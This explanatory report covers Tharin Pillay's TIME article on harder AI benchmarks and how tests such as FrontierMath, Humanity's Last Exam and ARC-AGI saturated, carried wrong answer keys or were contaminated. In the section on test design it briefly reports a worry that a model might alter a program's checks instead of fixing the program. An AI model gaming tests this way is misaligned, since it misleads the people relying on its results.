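# Tharin Pillay's TIME reporting on the race to build harder AI tests

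## The December 2024 article and why AI tests were running out

An evaluation is any test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers need evaluations because they don't know in advance what abilities a model will gain from training. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a score, which lets people compare models. By late 2024, the leading models were getting top marks on many familiar benchmarks and on human exams such as the SAT and the US bar exam. On 24 December, TIME published Tharin Pillay's *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*, an article about researchers writing harder tests.

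Pillay is an editorial fellow at TIME. According to his author page, *Tharin Pillay*, he is interested in how AI and other digital technologies change people, and the Tarbell Fellowship, a programme for journalists who cover AI, supports his work.

OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model on 20 December prompted the article, which appeared four days later. The model scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the available models had managed 2% a month earlier. Models were improving quickly even on the new tests. Pillay argued that these tests were still worth building because they could help people understand what advanced systems can do and give early warning if a model became capable of, say, serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A test can give that warning only while scores still have room to rise, so it matters a good deal how long the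 test stays hard for models.

### How quickly tests wear out

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score so near its ceiling that better models no longer score much higher. Pillay describes benchmarks becoming saturated faster over time. In 2010, Fei-Fei Li and her team set up the ImageNet challenge, a contest in classifying photographs, and AI systems took five years to surpass humans at it. GLUE, a set of language tasks such as deciding whether two sentences are equivalent, came out in 2018, and the field considered it solved a year later. Its harder successor, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019, and models matched human performance within two years.

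The overall trend is right, but the series is less consistent than it looks. MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as philosophy, medicine and law, appeared in 2020 and was still perhaps the most popular benchmark four years later. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88% on it in May 2024, and the company's o1 later reached 92.3%. The milestones also differ. For ImageNet and SuperGLUE, Pillay counts the years until machines matched people, which isn't necessarily when a test stops being useful.

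*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) leaves human performance out of its definition of saturation for this reason. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to tell apart statistically and are also approaching the highest level observed. If the scores bunch together well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. Its saturation index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then computes exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error.

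Of the 60 language benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 scored 0.7 or higher on their index, which they class as high or very high saturation. That count depends on how the index treats test size. To stop the largest tests from dominating, the index treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so 10,000 questions count as 100. When they used the full n instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands, although most moved only to a neighbouring band and their order hardly changed. Age and small size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, though the effect of age was modest. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, which is a problem for test makers who rely on secrecy, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

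A more recent case fits Pillay's pattern. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, treats the retirement as the most visible sign of problems that researchers had been reporting for years, including errors in the reference answers.

Saturating a test did not mean that models had mastered the ability it was named after. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) had already argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that GLUE and ImageNet are finite collections of particular tasks, and that researchers were wrong to treat them as measures of general language or visual understanding. On that view, GLUE's rapid saturation is weak evidence about models' language ability and better evidence of the test's limits.

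### Wrong answers in the answer key

MMLU scores stall below 100% partly because some of the official answers are wrong. Marius Hobbhahn, director and co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Pillay that past a certain point, "more capable models will not give you significantly higher scores."

Errors in MMLU's questions put the real ceiling on scores below 100%. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts re-check 5,700 of the questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark contains errors. In virology, the experts found errors in 57% of the questions they checked.

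Suppose, then, that a test has 1,000 questions and that the key is wrong on 65 of them. The models below are invented.

| Model | Real mistakes on the 935 sound questions | Agreements with the 65 wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 93.5% |
| A | 10 | 0 | 92.5% |
| B | 20 | 0 | 91.5% |
| C | 20 | 15 | 93.0% |

Model B makes twice as many real mistakes as model A, but their scores differ by only one point. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 1.2 points, so nobody could tell from this test which model is better. Model C is no better than B, but it scores higher than A because it repeats 15 of the answer key's errors, perhaps having memorised them. On the real MMLU the ceiling is less strict, because some of the faulty questions are only vague or have two right answers, and a good model will sometimes agree with the key. Still, o1's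 92.3% was only about a point below 93.5%.

This reshuffling happened with the virology questions that Gema and colleagues checked. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model scored 57% and ranked 16th on all of them, but scored 93% and tied for first on only the questions without errors. Image tests have the same problem. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of a set of difficult pictures called ImageNet-Hard, reports that for each of the five most accurate models, 31% to 37% of errors were on pictures that its judges considered mislabelled.

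Some of the last few points that models miss on a test reflect real errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up samples from fifteen older benchmarks by correcting wrong answers and removing badly written questions. On most of the fifteen, faults in the test accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures, and the rest were genuine. On most of the cleaned sets, no model they tried in January 2025 got everything right. A majority failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which asks whether the pen or the coffee "got full of ink". Researchers who drop a test once models score 95% therefore miss a chance to learn whether a model is reliable on easy work.

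### Why a good test is hard to design

Hobbhahn called the design of tests for advanced systems "astonishingly hard", and a wrong answer key is the easiest part to fix. Testers want to measure a system's underlying ability, and a multiple-choice question is only a proxy for that. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows how imperfect that proxy can be. On two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer and older models did about equally well for the same amount of training computation. When the researchers put the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points, though the knowledge required had not changed.

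According to Hobbhahn, rigour also trades off against realism, because the real world is seldom like a laboratory. A tester can grade a multiple-choice question automatically and repeat it under identical conditions, but can do neither with a week of somebody's actual work, which is closer to what people want to know about.

Another problem is data contamination, the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can reproduce a correct answer without working it out, so contamination is easier to spot when the answer key is wrong and a model agrees with it anyway. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for questions on which stronger models agree with the key less often than weaker ones, which suggests an error in the key. Across 114 models and seven benchmarks, 95% of the 200 questions ranked most suspicious were mislabelled,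 as judged by a consensus of strong AI models rather than by human experts. One model, built to grade other models' answers, agreed with the faulty keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Either contamination or heavy tuning towards the benchmark would explain this, and Land and Bikel cannot tell the two apart from the answers alone.

Hobbhahn still worries about such tuning. He told Pillay that a developer may have an incentive to train on the evaluation, or the model itself may aim at what the test measures instead of what its makers intended. For example, a model asked to fix a program might alter the checks on the program instead. The situation had not improved much by October 2026. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has a much clearer idea of how to raise scores, though doing so is expensive, than of how to create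 meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

### Hardt's criticism and his remedy

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, has studied for years why benchmarks work at all. Quanta Magazine's interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

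His essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* explains the phrase. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test questions locked away. Instead, they put the questions on the internet and competed over them for years. In theory, this should have made the results worthless, but Hardt argues that they still had value because the models' rankings held up even though their scores did not. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size, retrained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, and found that they ranked in the same order.

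Language models upset this arrangement, because they train on much of the internet and outsiders don't know what a model has seen. Hardt is concerned here with a practice milder than contamination, in which a developer never touches the test's answers but trains a model on many questions of the same kind. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" and regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. But it makes comparisons between models unreliable, just as a student who crams for an exam can outscore a better one who doesn't.

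The remedy is to fine-tune every model (train it a little further) on the same task-specific data before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried this on 53 models. Before fine-tuning, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computation by 7 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. After equal fine-tuning, both leads fell to half a point or less. As a check, the researchers took only older models and fine-tuned half of them on the task data, which gave that half a lead of about the same size. Fine-tuning all of them then removed the lead.

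Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) then tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well each pair of benchmarks agreed on the order of the models, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The treatment raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before the treatment and 88% after it.

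*Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) treats benchmarking as a game in which developers can spend effort on inflating their scores. Under current rules the game has no stable outcome, so developers keep chasing small gains. If the organiser tunes every model before the test, the game has, under mild conditions, exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the models by their true quality.

The method is hard to apply in practice. The models that Zhang and colleagues ranked had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and an outside tester usually cannot retrain a closed model such as o3 as the method requires. Suitable practice material is also scarce. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that MMLU's training set consists largely of reading comprehension, and they found that one model's accuracy on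 a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the practice data. Their alternative needs only one solved example. The model then practises on the test questions without the answers, using its own most common answer to each question as the target.

A deeper problem for Pillay's purposes is that Hardt's method shows which of two models is better, whereas an early warning depends on whether a model can do something dangerous at all. Hardt himself argues that absolute scores carry over badly from one test to another. Equal preparation may still help safety testers looking for dangerous abilities, because it brings out skills that an unfamiliar format would hide. On a clinical diagnosis benchmark, models that scored poorly at first in Wang and Heckel's tests reached an accuracy comparable to doctors' after practice.

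### Whom Pillay quoted

Pillay's article relies on eight named people. In the table, a remark counts as an interview if Pillay reports it without linking to a public post.

| Person | Position in December 2024 | Test they helped build | Origin of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaime Sevilla | Director, Epoch AI (research institute) | FrontierMath | Post on X |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Associate director, Epoch AI | FrontierMath | Interview |
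| Marius Hobbhahn | Director, Apollo Research | None named in the article | Interview |
| Summer Yue | Director of research, Scale AI (data company) | Humanity's Last Exam | Interview |
| Hjalmar Wijk | Technical staff, METR (evaluation nonprofit) | RE-Bench | Interview |
| Michael Chen | Policy researcher, METR | None named in the article | Interview |
| Andrej Karpathy | OpenAI co-founder, no longer there | None named in the article | Post on X |
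| François Chollet | Co-founder, ARC Prize (runs ARC-AGI) | ARC-AGI | ARC Prize blog |

Five of the eight had helped build a test that the article covers, and Hobbhahn and Chen worked for organisations that test models; only Karpathy had done neither. The other seven know the weaknesses of tests better than most and were frank about several, but they also had reason to think that the world needs more and harder tests. Scale AI sells evaluations to the developers, and Hobbhahn was arguing for compulsory outside testing, the kind of work Apollo does. Pillay quoted nobody then working for a developer of the leading models, and no academic critics of benchmarks, such as Hardt or Raji.

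## FrontierMath: how fast a hard test was solved

Pillay's first example is o3's score of 25.2% on FrontierMath. The best models scored under 2% when Epoch AI announced the test in November 2024. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called o3's result "far better than our team expected so soon after release."

More than 60 mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Terence Tao, helped to create the roughly 300 problems. To prevent data contamination, all of the problems were new and Epoch AI published only a few samples. Many of the answers are 30-digit numbers, so guessing is useless. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current web page for the hardest problems, a model submits a short program that returns its answer and gets one point if the answer is right and none if it is wrong. Nobody marks the reasoning, so a model that finds a numerical shortcut scores as well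 as one that understands the problem.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, told Pillay that about a quarter of the problems were at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils. Half needed graduate training, and the remaining quarter came from current research and could take a leading expert several days. o3's score of 25.2%, about 76 problems out of 300, doesn't show which problems it solved. A model that solved every olympiad-level problem and nothing harder would score about the same, but o3 may well have missed some easy problems and solved some hard ones.

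### OpenAI's part in the test

Pillay did not mention that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's January 2025 statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems, and could see them and most of their solutions. Epoch AI was free to test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

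Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before the November launch but got permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced o3 and Epoch AI updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. When Pillay's article appeared four days later, the funding was public, but OpenAI's ownership of the problems and its access to the solutions were not.

Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems didn't know about OpenAI's funding either. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that an Epoch AI contractor complained about this on the forum LessWrong. Besiroglu apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. He added that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. But in its own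 statement, Epoch AI conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and that it had failed to tell them consistently.

Besiroglu also pointed to a holdout set, problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see, as a way to verify OpenAI's results independently. But Epoch AI was still finalising the set's 50 problems in January, so they could not have been used to check the 25.2% score that OpenAI had announced in December. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly. Even a company that keeps a promise not to train on the problems can benefit from having the answers, because it can test many versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score.

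OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the released model scored about 10% in Epoch AI's independent test. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have given the model better tools or more computing time in December, or tested it on an early set of 180 problems rather than the 290 in Epoch AI's own run. On 180 problems, 25.2% would be about 45 correct answers, not 76. These explanations don't require any cheating, but they do mean that the score Pillay reported was what OpenAI could get out of o3 under its own conditions, and that people who used the released model had less reason to expect such results.

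Privileged access probably doesn't explain most of the later progress. OpenAI was the only developer with that access, yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% on the hardest problems in 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

### Four times as many errors as expected

Besiroglu also told Pillay that an estimated 10% of the problems had incorrect solutions despite peer review, though the real figure was much higher. He said Epoch AI was trying to reduce the error rate to 5%.

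While testing its models, OpenAI found more errors than it expected, 量子位 reports. Epoch AI then used two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to search for suspect problems, and mathematicians reviewed the results. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the search had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid.

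The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June. By then Epoch AI had added 50 harder problems (Tier 4) to the original 300 (now called Tiers 1–3), making 350 in total. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so 42% of the total had contained errors. Among the original 300, which Besiroglu was talking about, 128 (43%) had errors. That count may include errors that didn't affect the answer, whereas Besiroglu was estimating wrong solutions. Even so, the share that Epoch AI flagged for fatal errors was more than three times his estimate.

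Wrong official answers lowered the highest possible score on FrontierMath, as they had on MMLU, but by much more. If a third of the official answers were wrong, the highest possible score was about 67%. Before the corrections, the best result was 50%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

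Better models account for only part of that rise. If the ceiling was 67%, GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved about three-quarters of the sound problems. If it would have done equally well on the repaired ones, the corrections alone would have raised its score from 50% to about 75%, more than half of the way to 94%. This estimate is rough, because the faulty problems may have been harder than the rest. But plotting FrontierMath scores across June 2026 as a single curve will overstate how much the models improved that summer.

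The errors also change the interpretation of o3's first score. If they were spread evenly across the levels of difficulty, olympiad problems with correct answers made up only about 17% of the test, so a score of 25.2% would have to include some harder problems. In an October 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Greg Burnham reported that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once and that less than 70% were within reach. Many of the others were probably out of reach because the test's own answers were wrong.

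### Tier 4 and its replacements

Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 in July 2025 because models were catching up with the original problems. Most of the problem writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each spent some weeks on a small piece of research, then condensed the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. At the launch, models had solved only three of the 50 problems across all attempts, and had relied on correct assumptions that they hadn't properly justified. Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

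The test took 14 months to solve. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model. Jay Pantone, the Marquette University mathematician who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that this solution was quite close to his own. According to 量子位, Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, also uses the word "saturated".

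"Every problem solved" means that each problem had been solved by at least one model at some point. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, equivalent to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, equivalent to 37. The three-problem gap is about 1.4 standard errors, too small to say with confidence which model is better. Tier 4 therefore fits Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation, at least for these two models.

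| Date | Best reported score | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Under 2% | Original set |
| December 2024 | 25.2% (o3, tested by OpenAI) | Original set |
| July 2025 | About 5% | Tier 4 |
| End of 2025 | 40% | Original set |
| First half of 2026 | 50% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | Original set |
| September 2026 | 94% | Original set, corrected |
| September 2026 | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | Tier 4, corrected |

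The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, can still track progress after a single test saturates. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through complex problems. Epoch AI found that the index's top score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

A composite index still needs new tests. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes classic benchmarks as text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer in several hours. It argues that this design is obsolete and that test makers must give up at least one of these features. FrontierMath's successors no longer require that humans can already do the task.

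The earlier of the two, FrontierMath: Open Problems, began as a pilot in January 2026 and consists of questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one, a problem in combinatorics. AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* reports that Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem, confirmed the solution, and that three other models later solved it. Epoch AI expanded the test in July, as it announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

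The other successor, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), appeared on 1 September. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were important, difficult and still unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. The test therefore needs no answer key and avoids the kind of mistake that spoiled so much of the original FrontierMath, although someone could still translate a problem into Lean incorrectly. Because the problems were unsolved, models also couldn't have memorised the solutions.

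One weakness of the new test is that a model may find the right idea and still fail, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of another Erdős problem that an OpenAI model had resolved. The ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the ordinary proof could cite.

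Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. These raised its total to five and cost over $220,000. The model's success varied a lot between attempts. It disproved one statement in all six tries but solved two of the other problems only once in three tries.

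By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the test's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month of more than 700 proofs, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. The low official scores therefore show what a model could do within a fixed budget, but they poorly predicted what the strongest unreleased model would do a few weeks later. Each published solution also adds to the risk of contamination for future models.

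### How the forecasts turned out

Like Sevilla's team, Todd expected slower progress. In August 2025, he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025.

The corrections to the test don't explain the miss in the first of these forecasts, because models passed 32% while the errors were still there. But they make the second harder to judge. Todd describes the 94% score in September 2026 as more than three years early, but on the original version of the test, a model probably couldn't have scored 97% without repeating the test's wrong answers.

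Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. He didn't know whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also thought about scores in the wrong way. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, and o3's jump from 2% to 25.2% was larger than the climb from there to 94%. This rule can't hold near the top of a test, where scores have no room to double, but it explains why forecasters took false comfort from low scores.

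His review covers other measures, and most of the errors were also underestimates. He predicted that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and they reached 53% a year before that date. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion in July. AI experts were more accurate than superforecasters or the public but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point, and there has been none.

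Forecasts were furthest off about when AI would solve open problems in mathematics. In a survey from December 2024, the month of Pillay's article, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, though by Todd's account formally validating it could take several years. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's internal models. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had suspected that solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, might be a long way from having new ideas. But GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem in the same month that OpenAI published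 its Millennium Prize solution.

Besiroglu expected any system that could solve FrontierMath to come close, within a couple of years, to automating many other fields of science and engineering, though he was careful not to call maths "the fundamental thing". If that period began when models saturated the test in September 2026, it ends in about September 2028, so it is too early to judge his forecast.

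The clearest evidence of change so far comes from mathematics, which he wasn't talking about. According to Epoch AI, 25% of maths preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. The evidence from other fields is mixed. AI companies report that models do a growing share of AI research, but in November Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on any task from its own work. The best model at maths also isn't necessarily the best at engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on a maths version of the Epoch index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software version.

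The new theorems may take time to be useful. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical applications of OpenAI's October results, but he had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. A newsletter that Epoch AI published after Besiroglu's interview made a narrower prediction than his, that reasoning models would become superhuman at abstract tasks whose answers are easy to verify. The results of 2026 fit that prediction well. Much of science and engineering depends on experiments, which are slow and expensive to check, and Besiroglu's forecast will need evidence from those fields.

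## Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI and Pokémon: what a score says about ability

The researchers in Pillay's article disagreed about what a test should measure. Summer Yue was collecting hard academic questions, and Michael Chen thought knowledge was worth testing for its own sake. François Chollet preferred puzzles that reading would not help solve. Andrej Karpathy thought that models could already solve hard problems if someone laid them out clearly, and that their real weakness was long tasks. The choice matters because the same model can do very well on one kind of test and badly on another.

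### Testing what models know

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions in many academic subjects. Yue told Pillay that it would have 20 to 50 times as many questions as FrontierMath, or 6,000 to 15,000. The final version has 2,500, about eight times as many as FrontierMath. The organisers invited questions from academics and the public, and planned to admit only those that all existing models got wrong.

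This rule guaranteed low first scores, however much the models knew. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers, and the organisers screen them with a model that can answer 80% of the other 950. The organisers discard the 760 questions the model gets right and keep the 190 it gets wrong, along with the 50 faulty ones, where its answer disagrees with the official one. The model scores zero on the resulting 240-question exam, although it could answer most of the questions submitted. The screening also raises the share of wrong official answers from 5% to 21%.

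The first real scores were nearly as low. When the exam came out in January 2025, GPT-4o scored about 3% and o1 about 9%. They scored above zero partly because models' answers vary between attempts, so a model can fail a question during screening and get it right later. These results showed that the screening had worked, but they were a poor measure of how far models were from expert knowledge.

Many of the exam's answers turned out to be wrong, at least in some subjects. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for biology, estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. For example, the official answer to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists had made only a few atoms. FutureHouse blamed the review process, which didn't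 require reviewers to verify a question writer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. The exam's makers ran their own expert review of the disputed subjects, put the figure at about 18%, and promised to keep revising the questions.

Scores have since risen a long way. In OpenAI's September 2026 comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. If 18% of all the official answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 82%, and Fable 5.1 would already be getting nearly four-fifths of the questions with correct official answers right. Both models had tools, which on this exam usually means web search and the ability to run code, so the scores measure research skill as well as recall.

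The exam still separates leading models. GPT-6 Astra, which was ahead on FrontierMath, trails the other model here by more than five standard errors. Yue's exam has therefore lasted longer than FrontierMath, though its faulty questions may be part of the reason.

Researchers disagreed about whether older tests such as MMLU and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) measure reasoning or only knowledge. Chen defended both tests, saying that even if they measure only knowledge, "it's still really useful to test for knowledge."

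Pillay described GPQA as one of the few recent benchmarks that models had not yet saturated, but they were already close. Four days earlier, OpenAI had announced that o3 scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a carefully checked subset of 198 questions. By September 2026, the six models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, a gap of about seven questions. Those scores give roughly 0.9 out of 1 on Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index.

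Chen's argument holds up better for tests that also count made-up answers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that on a knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. That rate is how often a model that doesn't know the right answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting it doesn't know. GPQA scores don't show how often this happens.

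He also saw "productive work to be done on the simpler side of tasks". His example was SimpleBench, a set of questions an average high-school student would find easy. One sample question is full of arithmetic about ice cubes, but the reader only has to notice that someone has put them in a hot frying pan. When Pillay wrote, the best models scored about 42%, and a small group of people averaged 84%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76% in late 2025. Vendrow and colleagues' question about stirring coffee with a pen also supports Chen's view.

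### Puzzles that knowledge doesn't help with

Chollet designed ARC-AGI to remove the advantage of having read a lot. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the puzzles require no language or facts about the world. They assume only ideas that children usually acquire before age four, such as what an object is and how to count. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old solutions shouldn't help much.

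GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% within the $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with far more computation. Pillay quoted Chollet calling this "a genuine breakthrough in adaptability and generalization", but left out several caveats from the same post, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

OpenAI tested o3 on ARC-AGI with two different amounts of computation. The cheaper run cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, according to *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024). The more expensive run used about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI didn't disclose its price, but if the price rose in proportion, each puzzle cost nearly $2,900. The extra computation roughly halved the model's failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

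Another was practice. In his announcement, which Willison quotes, Chollet acknowledged that OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. ARC Prize publishes those puzzles to introduce solvers to the basic ideas they will need, so using them wasn't cheating, but it is what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task. ARC Prize had not yet tested a version of o3 without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the jump from 5% came from practice.

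Chollet also didn't regard o3 as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The model still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to struggle with the next version of the test. ARC Prize announced that version, ARC-AGI-2, on 24 March 2025, and the o3 that OpenAI released the following month scored under 3% on it.

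Models then took about 18 months to nearly solve ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% in September 2026, and the other four models OpenAI listed results for scored between 89% and 93%. ARC Prize also runs a contest for systems that can work offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

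One model in the contest scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, though it was trained from scratch and had only 76 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It can't have had anything like general intelligence. A specialised program can evidently solve a good share of the puzzles meant to resist such programs, so a moderate score on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence of broad ability.

### One model, two scores

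ARC-AGI-3, announced on 25 March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. A model has to work them out by experimenting and then win, and its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. About 500 members of the public supplied the human baseline, and people could solve every game. R&D World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best initial score among models, at 0.50%.

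Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and ways to act, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, called a provider adapter, uses features the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them.

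| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not listed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not listed |

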